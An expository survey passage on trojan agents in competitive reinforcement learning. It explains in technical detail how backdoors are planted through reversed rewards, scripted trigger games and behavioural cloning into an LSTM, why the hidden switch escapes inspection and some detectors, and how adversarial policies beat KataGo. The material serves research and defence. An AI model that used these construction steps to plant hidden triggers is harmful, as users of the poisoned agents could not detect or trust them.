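# Trigger-Action Backdoors in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: How Trojan Agents Are Made, How They Fail and How They Are Found

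## Agents that learn by reward, and the competitive games used to test them

A trigger-action backdoor is a hidden behaviour in a reinforcement-learning agent that another agent can switch on by moving in a particular way. The compromised agent competes normally until the movement appears, then fails, often by falling over. Researchers call the compromised agent a trojan agent, the movement a trigger action, and the agent that performs it the trigger agent. In *BACKDOORL*, Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021) built what they describe as the first such attack on competitive agents, using simulated robots that race and wrestle each other. The attack depends on how these agents learn and what they can see of one another.

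### Reward, return and policy

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each discrete time step $t$, the environment is in a state $s_t$, a complete description of the simulated world. For two robots, the state would include the position and velocity of every body part. An agent usually receives only part of the state, called its observation $o_t$. It responds with an action $a_t$, such as a set of forces at its joints. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward $r_t$. An episode is one complete run, here one game.

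A policy, written $\pi$, is the function that maps what the agent observes to the action it takes. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights, written $\theta$. The output is often a probability distribution over actions, from which the agent draws one. (Many papers write the policy as a function of the state $s$ even where the agent sees only part of it.)

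Training aims at the discounted return, the sum of all rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t, \qquad 0<\gamma<1$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much less a reward counts the later it arrives. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) designed the robot contests in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* and set $\gamma$ to 0.995. With that setting, a reward 200 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

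This procedure does not check whether the reward describes what the agent's eventual user wants. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors called TrojAI, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) observe that altering the reward function alone is often enough to train a poisoned agent. In such cases, the attacker does not need to change the learning algorithm.

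### Two players, and what each one sees

The standard model of an environment with two agents is the two-player Markov game. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions for each player ($A_1$ and $A_2$), a transition function $T$ and a reward function for each player ($R_1$ and $R_2$). The transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions. Each player's objective is to maximise its own discounted return, and how good an action is for one player depends on what the other does.

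Now suppose player two's policy $\pi_2$ never changes. Player two's action is then just a draw from a fixed distribution, and one can fold it into the rules of the world:

$$T_1(s,a_1)=T(s,a_1,a_2), \qquad R_1'(s,a_1,s')=R_1(s,a_1,a_2,s'), \qquad a_2\sim\pi_2(\cdot\mid s)$$

Here $s'$ is the next state. This leaves a one-player problem with states $S$, actions $A_1$, transitions $T_1$ and rewards $R_1'$. The opponent is now part of player one's environment, so any ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can train player one. Player one needs to play against the opponent many times but does not need its weights. If the frozen opponent has an internal memory, that memory is also part of the state, and player one cannot see it.

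The frozen opponent is a realistic assumption. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) point out that developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. An attacker can therefore practise against a deployed agent, as can a defender who suspects it has a backdoor.

Trigger actions also require that each player's movements show up in the other's input. In the contests of Bansal and colleagues, an agent observes its own joint angles, joint velocities and contact forces, and its opponent's relative position and joint angles. If the opponent raises an arm, several numbers in the agent's observation change. Guo, Li and colleagues (2022) write in *PolicyCleanse* that in competitive games generally, one agent can in theory manipulate its opponent's observations through well-crafted actions. It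 needs no access to the opponent's sensors or software.

Gleave and colleagues showed how strong this channel can be. They trained an opponent against a fixed humanoid runner, and the opponent learned to win 86% of games without ever standing up. They then set the runner's input for the opponent's position to a constant, and this "masked" runner beat the same opponent in 99% of games. The opponent had therefore been winning almost entirely through what the runner saw, rather than by getting in its way. Masking also made the runner worse against a normal opponent, which won 78% of games against the masked runner and only 47% against the unmasked one. The runner's weakness was not a backdoor, because nobody had planted it, but a backdoor can use the same channel.

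### Learning from reward, learning by copying, and memory

Most of the agents in this literature learn by a policy-gradient method. The agent plays a batch of episodes, and the algorithm estimates for each action an advantage $\hat{A}_t$, meaning how much better the action turned out than the average action in that situation. It then shifts the weights so that actions with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative one less so. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the usual variant, limits how far a single update can go. With $\rho_t$ for the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, PPO maximises the average of

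$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)$$

where the clip function holds the ratio within the stated range. With $\epsilon=0.2$, the value Bansal and colleagues used, raising a good action's probability beyond 1.2 times its old value earns nothing further.

Behavioural cloning needs no reward at all. Someone records an expert's games as pairs of states and actions, and a new network learns to reproduce the expert's action in each state. If $s_i^{(t)}$ and $a_i^{(t)}$ are the state and the expert's action at step $t$ of game $i$, training minimises

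$$\sum_i\sum_t \ell\big(\pi(s_i^{(t)}),\,a_i^{(t)}\big)$$

where $\ell$ measures the gap between the predicted action and the expert's, for example the squared error. This is ordinary supervised learning, the same kind that trains an image classifier. The quality of the copy depends entirely on the recordings. If the "expert" throws some of its games, the student learns to throw them too.

A plain feed-forward network has no memory. Its output depends on the current observation and nothing else, so once a signal has left the observation it can influence the agent only through whatever physical effect it has already had. A recurrent network passes an internal state from each step to the next. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) is the common type, and its core is a cell $c_t$ with the update rule

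$$c_t = f_t\odot c_{t-1} + i_t\odot \tilde{c}_t$$

Here $\tilde{c}_t$ is new content computed from the current input, and $\odot$ multiplies element by element. The forget gate $f_t$ and the input gate $i_t$ take values between 0 and 1, which the network learns to set. When $f_t$ is near 1 and $i_t$ is near 0, the cell keeps its contents, so something the agent saw once can keep affecting its actions after it is out of view. Reese and colleagues used a grid world in which an agent sees an object in a room, travels down a corridor and must turn towards the matching object at the end, without ever being able to see both at once. They concede that this is a weak test of memory, because the agent can solve it by remembering one fact. A backdoor needs little more, roughly the one fact that the trigger has appeared. The memory fades, and Wang and colleagues put its useful span at hundreds of steps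 at most. They chose LSTM policies for their trojan agents so that a short trigger could have a lasting effect.

### The contests and their rules

Bansal and colleagues built their games in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, to find out whether simple competitive rules could produce complex motor skills. The agents have one of two bodies. The ant is four-legged with 8 powered joints, and it is hard to knock over. The humanoid stands on two legs, has 17 powered joints and falls easily. Later backdoor research took up three of the four games, one of them with both bodies. (The fourth, a penalty shootout, drops out of the story.)

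| Game | Bodies | Who wins | When it is a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal | Two ants, or two humanoids | The first agent to reach its own finish line, on the far side of the arena | Neither reaches its line |
| You Shall Not Pass | Two humanoids, a runner and a blocker | The runner if it reaches the line behind the blocker, otherwise the blocker | Never |
| Sumo | Two humanoids in a round arena | The agent still standing after it has touched its opponent and the opponent has fallen | Time runs out, or an agent falls before its opponent has touched it |

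The original Sumo rules also let an agent win by pushing its opponent out of the ring. An agent gains 1,000 points for a win and loses 1,000 for a defeat, except that a blocker that has stopped the runner but is lying on the ground at the end gets zero.

In Run to Goal and Sumo, the reward function penalizes both players 1,000 points for a tie, the same as for a defeat. An agent trained on that reward has no reason to prefer a tie to a loss, though someone reading a table of results may care about the difference. In Sumo, a game also counts as a tie if an agent falls over before being touched. When Wang and colleagues set ordinary agents against each other, 34.4% of Sumo games ended in a tie, compared with 3.0% of Run to Goal games with ants and 1.4% with humanoids. A drop in an agent's win rate can therefore come from extra defeats or extra ties.

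Games with the same name can also have different rules in different papers. Gleave and colleagues removed the contact condition from Sumo to allow for attacks that work without touching the opponent, so a player wins whenever it is standing and its opponent has fallen. Wang and colleagues kept the condition, so the two groups' Sumo percentages are not directly comparable.

Learning to play these games well takes a lot of training. A humanoid acting at random never wins, so Bansal and colleagues began with small rewards at every step for standing and moving, and phased them out over roughly the first 10 to 15% of training. Each agent then practised against randomly chosen older versions of its opponent, because practice against the newest version let one side become so much stronger that the other never caught up. Gleave and colleagues report that the resulting policies were trained for between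 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps. Few users would want to repeat that, and those who download a finished policy or pay someone else to train one have to trust whoever did the training.

### Early history: from stop signs to Atari

That same dependence on other people's training prompted the first work on backdoors, which concerned image classifiers. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained backdoored classifiers for handwritten digits and US street signs that performed as well as clean models on a user's own tests. A sticker on a stop sign made the street-sign model label it a speed limit. Retraining the network for another task did not remove the backdoor, and the trigger still reduced accuracy by 25% on average.

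Two groups extended backdoor attacks to reinforcement learning in early 2019, about a month apart, each believing it was first. Yang, Iyer and colleagues (2019), in *Design of Intentional Backdoors in Sequential Models*, used a small maze where an agent sees only the 3×3 grid of squares around it and has to avoid holes. The user wants the agent to reach the top right corner, and the attacker wants it to reach the top left. In the demonstration, a coloured patch appeared in the agent's view only at step 12, and the agent turned towards the attacker's corner and kept going. The policy was an LSTM, and its memory made the switch permanent. The group also found unintentional triggers, patterns nobody had chosen that could activate the hidden policy.

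Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019), in *TrojDRL*, attacked agents that play Atari video games, and wrote down what a successful backdoor has to achieve. Let $R(\pi,E)$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $E$, and let $\tilde{E}$ be the same environment with the trigger present. For a normally trained policy $\pi^*$ and a trojan policy $\tilde{\pi}$, the attacker wants the largest possible gap $R(\pi^*,E)-R(\tilde{\pi},\tilde{E})$, subject to

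$$|R(\pi^*,E)-R(\tilde{\pi},E)|<\epsilon_1 \quad\text{and}\quad |R(\pi^*,E)-R(\pi^*,\tilde{E})|<\epsilon_2$$

for some small $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$. The first constraint keeps the trojan policy as good as an honest one when no trigger appears. The second requires the trigger to leave an honest policy unharmed, and so separates a planted fault from a weakness that any trained agent might have.

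Their trigger was a 3×3 block of pixels in the top left corner of the screen. During training they stamped it on a few frames and set the reward on those frames to +1 for an action of the attacker's choice and −1 for any other. Stamping 20,000 of 80 million frames (0.025%) was enough for this targeted version. In Breakout, a game of keeping a ball in play, a trojan agent that saw the block continuously lost a life after 24 frames on average, while an ordinary agent lasted 723. Without the block the two lasted about as long, at 660 and 613 frames, with wide variation in both. A variant that rewarded random actions did comparable damage and was harder to detect. Neural Cleanse, a method that tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model, recovered something close to the block from the targeted Breakout agent but failed on the random-action one.

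Both attacks write the trigger directly into the agent's input. That is easy in a maze or a video game, where the attacker can edit the screen, but someone sharing a road with a self-driving car cannot edit its camera feed. The TrojAI test team had the same concern about realism, so in a simulated driving task they replaced the edited input with moving bystanders. Reese and colleagues report that bystanders flanking or tailing the vehicle could set off a backdoor that made it steer for the obstacle it was supposed to avoid, while bystanders wandering at random did not. The team's brief experiments with several agents learning at once gave mixed results.

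## What a trigger action is and how it differs from other attacks

Bystanders who flank a simulated car change its input just by moving, and a trigger action works the same way. It is a sequence of actions $(a_{\mathrm{trg}}^{(0)}, a_{\mathrm{trg}}^{(1)},\dots)$ by one agent that switches a trojan agent from its winning policy, the normal one, to its failing policy. Every action in the sequence has to be legal, meaning that it belongs to the set $A_2$ of actions that the game allows the trigger agent anyway. The sequence also has to reach the trojan agent through the environment's dynamics and by no other route:

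$$s_{t+1}\sim T(s_t,\,a_{1,t},\,a_{\mathrm{trg}}^{(i)}),\qquad o_{t+1}=O(s_{t+1})$$

Here $a_{1,t}$ is the trojan agent's own action, and $O$ selects the part of the state that the trojan agent observes. During the game, the attacker chooses only the trigger agent's actions. The physics of the environment then determines the trojan agent's next observation, which also depends on the trojan agent's own movements.

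This restricts the attacker considerably. As Gleave and colleagues point out, a trader can place orders that show up in a rival's data feed but cannot alter anyone else's orders. In humanoid Sumo, an agent observes 395 numbers by Guo and colleagues' count, and only 24 of them are the opponent's joint positions, which an attacker controls most directly.

### Choosing a trigger: why standing still

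An attacker wants a trigger that the trojan agent can tell apart from normal play, that looks unremarkable to an onlooker, and that ends quickly. *BACKDOORL* (Wang et al.) puts the first requirement under "effectiveness" (the trojan agent should fail with high probability once the trigger appears) and the other two under "stealthiness".

These demands conflict. The more a trigger movement resembles ordinary play, the harder it is for the trojan agent's network to recognize, and the more often the agent will miss the trigger or fail when nobody has triggered it. Short triggers are also harder to recognize because they fill fewer observations. They end sooner too, so the network has to remember them while the agent goes on to lose. Longer triggers generally made the trojan agent lose more often, but they were also easier to spot.

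Wang and colleagues chose standing still as the trigger in all four of their set-ups, for two reasons they describe as contradictory. A motionless opponent looks less suspicious than one making strange movements, but standing still is also unlike what a trained runner or wrestler normally does, so the trojan agent can learn to recognise it. They tried two other triggers, a shift to the left and a bent left arm, and both worked, though with varying strength. They also judge that the human eye could not pick out the trigger in any experiment, but they report no test with observers.

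The rules of the game also constrain the choice of trigger. In the races, the trigger agent stood still at the beginning, where a pause is easy to mistake for a slow start. In Sumo, such an early trigger would have failed because a fall before contact only ties the game. The Sumo attack worked best when the trigger came about 60 time steps into the game.

Standing still also helps meet one of the constraints that Kiourti and colleagues placed on a backdoor, that the trigger should leave an honest agent unharmed. An opponent that pauses in a race normally gives the other runner free time. For example, the masked runner of Gleave and colleagues in effect saw a motionless opponent for the whole game, and it still won almost every time against the opponent that lay on the ground. Since an honest agent does not collapse when its opponent stands still, an agent that does is behaving very strangely.

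The drawback is that innocent opponents may also stand still. If one does so for long enough, the trojan agent could fail with no attacker present, and the owner might investigate.

### Edited inputs, and signals that take time

An observation trigger is a signal that the attacker writes directly into the agent's input, like the block of pixels in the Atari attack. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, give a general definition of a backdoored policy $\pi^{bd}$ that fits this case well. Let $f_\delta$ be a function that stamps the trigger $\delta$ onto an input $x$. Then

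$$\pi^{bd}(\cdot\mid x)\approx\pi^{cl}(\cdot\mid x),\qquad \pi^{bd}(\cdot\mid f_\delta(x))\approx\pi^{tar}(\cdot\mid f_\delta(x))$$

where $\pi^{cl}$ is a clean policy and $\pi^{tar}$ is the behaviour the attacker wants. They use this notation for trigger actions as well, but there $f_\delta$ is no longer a function the attacker can choose freely. It stands for whatever the physics does with the trigger agent's movements, and the result differs from game to game. The same pause looks different to a trojan agent that is running at full speed and to one that has just stumbled.

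An attacker can also edit an agent's inputs without having planted a backdoor. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, perturbed the inputs of honestly trained agents in four Atari games. Agents trained with all three of the learning algorithms tested were vulnerable, though two of the algorithms seemed to produce more resistant policies. Attacks can therefore differ both in how the attacker reaches the agent and in where the weakness came from.

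| | Somebody planted the weakness | The weakness arose in ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker edits the agent's input | Observation trigger (the pixel block in Atari) | Perturbed input (Huang and colleagues) |
| The attacker acts in the shared environment | Trigger action (Wang and colleagues) | Adversarial policy (Gleave and colleagues) |

Triggers also differ in how long they take. Yu and colleagues call a trigger "instant" if it fits in a single time step, such as a 3×3 patch of pixels, and "sequential" if it is spread over several steps, such as four consecutive actions by an opponent. Observation triggers can also be sequential, because an attacker who can edit inputs may spread the edit over several frames, each of which can look harmless on its own.

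Trigger actions in the robot games almost have to be sequences. A humanoid's joints cannot jump from one position to another in a single step, so one unusual action barely changes what the opponent observes. Wang and colleagues hoped that memory would let an attacker show the trigger for as little as one step, but the triggers they report testing lasted from five to 100 steps. Guo and colleagues rebuilt the attack with 25-step triggers and gave each trojan agent its own random sequence of actions. A humanoid has 17 powered joints, so a 25-step trigger for it consists of 425 numbers.

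Another reason standing still is a sequential trigger is that an agent in these games observes the positions of its opponent's joints but not their velocities. An opponent seen upright in a single observation could have stopped or could be in the middle of a stride. The agent has to compare several steps to tell which, and a feed-forward network cannot do this, though it may get a clue if the opponent is still at its starting place long after the game began. The trojan agent therefore needs memory both to recognise the trigger and to keep acting on it.

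### A borderline case on a ring road

A year before BackdooRL, *Stop-and-Go* (Wang, Sarkar and colleagues, 2020) described a backdoor that another driver could trigger. The agent controls one autonomous car among human-driven cars on a simulated 230-metre ring road. Human drivers on such a road produce waves of braking and accelerating even when nothing has gone wrong, and the agent learns to smooth them out. Its input is the position and speed of its own car and the car ahead. The trigger is a particular combination of the two cars' speeds and the gap between them, which the attacker produces by driving the car in front.

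In an "insurance attack", the attacker tries to make the autonomous car hit them from behind, since in many countries the driver behind is at fault. The trigger region lies around a speed of 4.0 m/s for the autonomous car and 2.0 m/s for the car ahead, with a gap of 2.4 metres. An honest controller in that position braked at 2.98 m/s² and avoided a collision. The backdoored one accelerated and crashed within a second in all 20 simulations, which started from different initial conditions. A second version of the attack brings back traffic jams. When the attacker slowed slightly at a distance of about 13 metres, the backdoored controller braked hard where an honest one would have sped up a little, and traffic waves reappeared about 25 seconds later. Without a trigger, the backdoored controller's average cumulative reward was 468.2, against 469.2 for the honest one.

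The attack meets the main condition for a trigger action, because the attacker only drives a car and never tampers with a sensor. Wang and colleagues nonetheless class it with the older attacks, arguing that the controller does not interact with the other vehicles, so the attacker is in effect making limited edits to the controller's observations. That argument is hard to reconcile with the controller driving its car into someone else's.

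A better reason to hesitate over calling Stop-and-Go a trigger action is that its trigger is a state, not a sequence of actions. It does not matter who produced the combination of speeds and distance, or how, and the attacker does not directly set one part of it, the autonomous car's own speed. The trigger is also instant in Yu and colleagues' sense. In the insurance attack, the condition stays true from the moment it arises until the cars collide, so the controller needs no memory, and the team used a plain feed-forward network. Stop-and-Go is probably best described as a state trigger that an attacker reaches through legal actions.

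It does improve on the later work in one respect, which is that it puts a number on stealth. The team measured how far a trigger $x$ lies from ordinary traffic data with the Mahalanobis distance,

$$d(x)=\sqrt{(x-\bar{x})^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\bar{x})}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average of the genuine data and $\Sigma$ its covariance matrix. The distance grows as a point departs from the average in ways that the genuine data rarely do. The team's cut-off, meant to take in 99% of the genuine data, was 26.98. The centre of the trigger region scored 15.48 for the traffic-jam attack and 8.8 for the insurance attack, so neither would stand out as an outlier.

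But normal traffic can accidentally produce a trigger that resembles it. The clean runs showed no sign of this, though there were only three, each with 400 seconds of control on a closed loop where the cars soon settle into even spacing. On a real road, a car ahead has many more chances to slow down at a distance that sets off the backdoor.

### Weaknesses that nobody planted

An adversarial policy, like a trigger action, affects the victim only through the attacker's moves in the game. But the victim's developer trained it without a backdoor, so the attacker has to find a weakness.

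Gleave and colleagues used PPO to train opponents against the published agents of Bansal and colleagues. Each opponent trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the number used to train its victim, and received a positive reward for winning and a negative one for losing or tying. Training took about eight hours on four processor cores, which was enough to produce the opponent that beat the runner while lying on the ground.

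In Sumo a wrestler who falls loses, so the opponent learned to kneel in the middle of the ring instead of lying down. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games. Against the other two victims it won 62% and 45% of games, which was worse than ordinary opponents did. The method also did much worse in Sumo with ants, where 15 numbers in the observation describe the opponent's joints instead of 24.

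Retraining helped the runner only against the opponent it practised with. That adversarial opponent's win rate fell from 87% to around 10%, but a new opponent trained against the improved runner won at least as often as the first had before the retraining. The new opponent won by tripping the runner up, which the team took as a hopeful sign that the runner was now harder to confuse.

These were mediocre players in a difficult simulation, but stronger agents can be beaten too. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an opponent that attacks KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Amateurs could easily beat this opponent, but it won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo searched enough to play well beyond any human's level. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes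 over an hour on good home hardware.

The adversary won by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. One member of the team, a strong Go player, learned the strategy from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot run by someone else.

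KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions of this kind. The original opponent soon stopped winning, but after the opponent was trained further, it won 47% of games against the patched program, still by capturing a ring. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then studied three defences.

- More practice on hand-written positions. A new ring attack won 56% of games against KataGo's network of May 2024, even with 65,536 positions searched per move. Another attack, which won 91% of games against the network of December 2023 at a lower level of search, did not involve a ring at all. It made KataGo give away two stones for nothing.
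- Nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers, but a fresh one with less than 5% of the defender's training compute won 81% of games at 512 positions per move.
- A different type of neural network, a vision transformer. It played at a professional level, and ring attacks beat it too.

As of mid-2024, none of the three defences had withstood a newly trained attacker. Changing the network made no difference, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness, which nobody planted, comes from training a program only against itself.

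Such a failure can look a lot like a backdoor, since a strong player loses to an opponent whose odd behavior a beginner could handle. The difference is how the weakness arose. Someone who planted a backdoor knows the trigger from the start, whereas KataGo's attackers had to find a weakness, using about 14% as much computing as its developers had used to train it. Nobody can tell just by watching games whether a weakness was planted. Comparing the agent with a clean one trained the same way would help, but someone who has downloaded a finished policy does not have one.

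One behavioural clue to a backdoor is that a trojan agent should keep failing after the trigger agent has returned to normal play. The adversarial humanoid, by contrast, had to keep its posture in the runner's view, and the ring attack takes most of a game of Go.

The evidence from Guo and colleagues is consistent with this. They searched for short sequences that make an agent collapse, testing 50 trojan and 50 benign agents per game, and found them only in trojan agents. They conclude that these were not natural weaknesses. That is reasonable for short sequences, but their search let the opponent act for only 10 steps with humanoids and 40 with ants, after which it had to stay passive. A benign agent can pass that test and still be vulnerable to an opponent that behaves strangely for the whole game, as the kneeling wrestler did.

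### Two hard cases

An agent may also lose because its opponent does something it never met in training. Gleave and colleagues tested whether this explained their results with two opponents, one that moved at random and one that applied no force to its joints. These opponents won less than 1% of games in Sumo and You Shall Not Pass, so unfamiliar behavior alone was not enough to beat the agent there. They won 30 to 50% of penalty shootouts, but even a lifeless goalkeeper wins when the kicker misses, so part of that figure may reflect poor kicking. Even if someone later learns to cause such losses on purpose, the opponent's movement is not a trigger action, because nobody trained the agent to fail in response to it.

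A Sumo agent that does contain a backdoor is a harder case. Guo and colleagues report that their humanoid Sumo trojan agents were likely to fall whenever the opponent's actions differed from the normal ones, whether or not they resembled the trigger. Even a search policy that had not yet learned anything could make them fall. They tentatively attribute this to overfitting. To keep its clean performance, the network may have learned the normal opponent's movements so closely that anything else worked as a trigger.

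The attacker's chosen sequence still satisfies the definition here because it is legal, works through the environment and switches on a planted failure. But a vast number of other movements also switch on that failure, so the sequence has lost most of its value as a secret signal. The agent appears to work normally only against opponents similar to those in its training games, so an owner who tested it against a few clumsy opponents would soon see it fall over. Gleave and colleagues' wrestlers, which had no backdoor, hardly ever lost to such opponents, although under slightly different rules. A trojan agent this sensitive combines a planted failing policy with an ordinary failure to generalise, and a tester who saw only the falls could not tell how much each contributed.

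## How a losing policy is hidden inside a winning one

A trojan agent that fails against any unusual opponent is of little use to an attacker, and how the agent is built partly determines whether it fails this way. Later researchers keep copying BackdooRL, a construction that Wang and colleagues presented in 2021 at IJCAI, an artificial-intelligence conference. The attacker first trains a policy that loses quickly, then writes a rule for playing to win until the trigger appears and losing afterwards, and finally trains one neural network to imitate the rule.

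### What the user can check

In this attack, a malicious developer supplies a trained policy to a user, who either pays the developer to train it or downloads a finished one. Before handing over the policy, the developer can alter the reward, script the practice games and choose the network. Afterwards, the developer can influence the agent only by playing against it.

Wang and colleagues assume that the user has the network's parameters and can check the program for anything odd in its structure, but cannot find a backdoor in the parameters. Guo and colleagues rebuilt the attack with two LSTM layers of 128 units each. In Run to Goal with humanoids, where an agent observes 380 numbers, a network of that size has roughly 390,000 weights, and no single weight encodes the instruction to lose.

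The user can also play test games, so the trojan agent must perform well when no trigger appears. Another option is to train the policy further on normal games. This weakened the backdoor in most of Wang and colleagues' tests but did not remove it.

This developer has more control than an attacker needs. *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who only supplies another agent for the victim to train with and plants the backdoor through that agent's legal moves.

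### Training an agent to lose quickly

The simplest way to lose is to stand still, but this can be slow. In Run to Goal with ants, a motionless ant blocks the other ant's path, and the opponent spends many steps getting around it. An ant that stepped aside before stopping would lose faster. Someone could write such behaviour by hand for each game, but Wang and colleagues wanted a method that needed no expert knowledge of the game.

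They adapted the attack of Gleave and colleagues, which freezes one player's policy and trains the other to beat it. Here the frozen player is an ordinary opponent, and PPO trains the other player to lose to it. The failing policy $\pi_{\mathrm{fail}}$ maximises

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(c-R_1(s_t,a_{1,t},s_{t+1})\big),\qquad c<0$$

where $R_1$ is the game's own reward. The minus sign turns the 1,000 points that a defeat costs into 1,000 points gained. The constant $c$ is a penalty for every step the game goes on.

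A small sum shows what the penalty does. Suppose the agent loses at step $T$, and ignore every reward except the one for the result. Its total is then

$$1000\,\gamma^{T}+c\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T}}{1-\gamma}$$

Wang and colleagues do not give their value of $c$, so the values below are illustrations, with $\gamma=0.995$.

| Penalty per step | Total for losing at step 54 | Total for losing at step 110 | Advantage of losing early |
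|---|---|---|---|
| None | 763 | 576 | 187 |
| $c=-1$ | 715 | 491 | 224 |
| $c=-5$ | 526 | 152 | 373 |

Discounting alone favours an early defeat, because later points count for less, and the penalty strengthens that preference. At this discount factor, each point of penalty per step has the same effect on the agent's choices as adding 200 points to the reward for losing.

In games that allow ties, reversing the reward can leave a policy with no reason to prefer losing to tying. Run to Goal and Sumo give a tie the same negative reward as a defeat, so the two remain equal after the reversal. If Wang and colleagues reversed the rewards set by Bansal and colleagues, the penalty pushed their failing policy towards whichever came sooner. In Sumo, the quickest result may well be a tie, reached by falling before the opponent makes contact. Wang and colleagues do not discuss this, but more than half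 of their triggered humanoid games in both Run to Goal and Sumo ended in ties.

Training usually converged after 40 to 60 epochs. Wang and colleagues then played the failing policy against a normal agent and counted the steps until the policy failed. For comparison, they did the same with a dummy agent that takes no action.

| Game | Average steps to fail, failing policy | Average steps to fail, dummy agent | Steps saved |
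|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (ants) | 223 | 266 | 16% |
| Run to Goal (humanoids) | 54 | 110 | 51% |
| You Shall Not Pass (humanoids) | 63 | 72 | 12% |
| Sumo (humanoids) | 40 | 61 | 34% |

The failing policy lost faster in all four games, though the gain in You Shall Not Pass was small. Wang and colleagues report only averages, not how much individual matches varied. The ants took far longer to lose than the humanoids, probably because an ant is hard to knock over, so its fastest way to lose is to move aside and wait for its opponent to reach the line.

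Guo and colleagues later found some evidence that planting a policy trained to lose works better than planting a simpler behaviour. They also built trojan agents whose planted behaviour was to stand still or move at random. These agents failed in at most 39.4% of games with ants and 75.9% with humanoids, less often than the agents with a fast-failing policy.

### A rule that anyone could read

With a failing policy and a normally trained winning policy in hand, the attacker can write the backdoor down directly:

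$$a_{1,t}=\begin{cases}\pi_{\mathrm{win}}(s_t) & g_t=0\\ \pi_{\mathrm{fail}}(s_t) & g_t=1\end{cases}$$

Here $g_t$ is 0 until the trigger appears and 1 from then on.

This program behaves exactly as the attacker wants, but Wang and colleagues reject it as a finished product because a user who inspected it would recognize the backdoor. An ordinary policy passes every observation through the same layers of arithmetic, while this program contains a branch, a variable that records whether a trigger has occurred, and a second policy that plays badly.

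In practice, the rule also needs a signal that the trigger has occurred. In the attacker's own simulator, the trigger agent's program can send that signal. A real game doesn't provide it, so the attacker would have to add code that watches the opponent for the trigger, which would look even more suspicious.

But the visible branch matters only if the user can see the program. Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Plan2Cleanse* that some users will reach a policy only through an interface that returns its actions, and these users would never see the branch.

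A hand-written rule may even be harder to find from the outside. *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) tested defences against "hard-coded" attacks without giving the defences access to the agent's internals. Two methods that search for the trigger, Neural Cleanse and Guo and colleagues' PolicyCleanse, scored close to 0.5 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A likely reason is that a written rule can respond only to the exact trigger, while a trained network also reacts to near misses, which a search can find.

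### Copying the rule into one network

To hide the rule, the attacker turns it into examples for a network to copy. They script two players and have them play each other many times. One player, the trigger agent, starts the trigger sequence with some probability and sets a flag, a true-or-false variable that marks the trigger as under way. It performs the actions in order, using a counter to keep its place, and then goes back to playing to win. The other player follows the hard-coded rule and can read the flag, so it doesn't have to detect the trigger on its own.

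The published pseudocode for the trigger agent leaves unclear how long the player's switch to losing lasts and how often the agent draws at random whether to start the trigger. The pseudocode lowers the flag when the trigger sequence ends, so a player that followed the flag literally would then start trying to win again. But Wang and colleagues describe games in which the player sees the trigger, switches and fails, so the switch presumably stays on until the game ends. The pseudocode also appears to make the random draw at every step. At 20% per step, only about one 60-step game in 650,000 would contain no trigger, so either the chance per step is tiny or the draw happens once per game. Chen and colleagues avoid this second question by training each trojan policy on a fixed mixture of 2,000 clean games and 500 poisoned ones.

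The attacker saves what the rule-following player observed and did at each step but leaves out the flag, so the data doesn't label games as clean or poisoned. Behavioural cloning then trains a new network on these recordings. The network learns to copy good moves from the clean games, where the opponent plays normally, and deliberate failure from the poisoned games, where the opponent performs the trigger.

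If the cloning loss is the squared error, one of the two that Wang and colleagues mention, it is possible to work out what an ideal student would do. Let $q_t$ be the probability that the trigger has occurred, given everything the agent has observed up to step $t$. The action with the smallest expected error is

$$\pi(o_0,\dots,o_t)=q_t\,\bar{a}_{\mathrm{fail}}+(1-q_t)\,\bar{a}_{\mathrm{win}}$$

where $\bar{a}_{\mathrm{fail}}$ and $\bar{a}_{\mathrm{win}}$ are the average actions that the two policies would take in that situation. Wang and colleagues do not derive this, and a real network only approximates it, but it helps to explain how the finished agent works. The network contains no explicit switch. It moves towards the failing policy to the extent that its observations make a trigger likely.

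When the evidence is clear, $q_t$ is close to 0 or 1 and the network behaves like the written rule. When it is unclear, the network blends the two policies, and the average of a good stride and a deliberate stumble may work as neither. With no evidence, $q_t$ equals the share of poisoned games in the recordings, so at a poisoning rate of 20% the agent mostly plays to win.

### Why the agent needs a memory

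Suppose the trigger lasts 25 steps, after which the opponent plays normally again. At step 40, the input to a feed-forward network shows only the opponent's normal play. If clean and poisoned games look alike at that moment, $q_t$ falls back to 0.2 and the agent starts trying to win again, unless it has already fallen over. The two-layer LSTM that Wang and colleagues used can still hold information about the trigger in its internal state.

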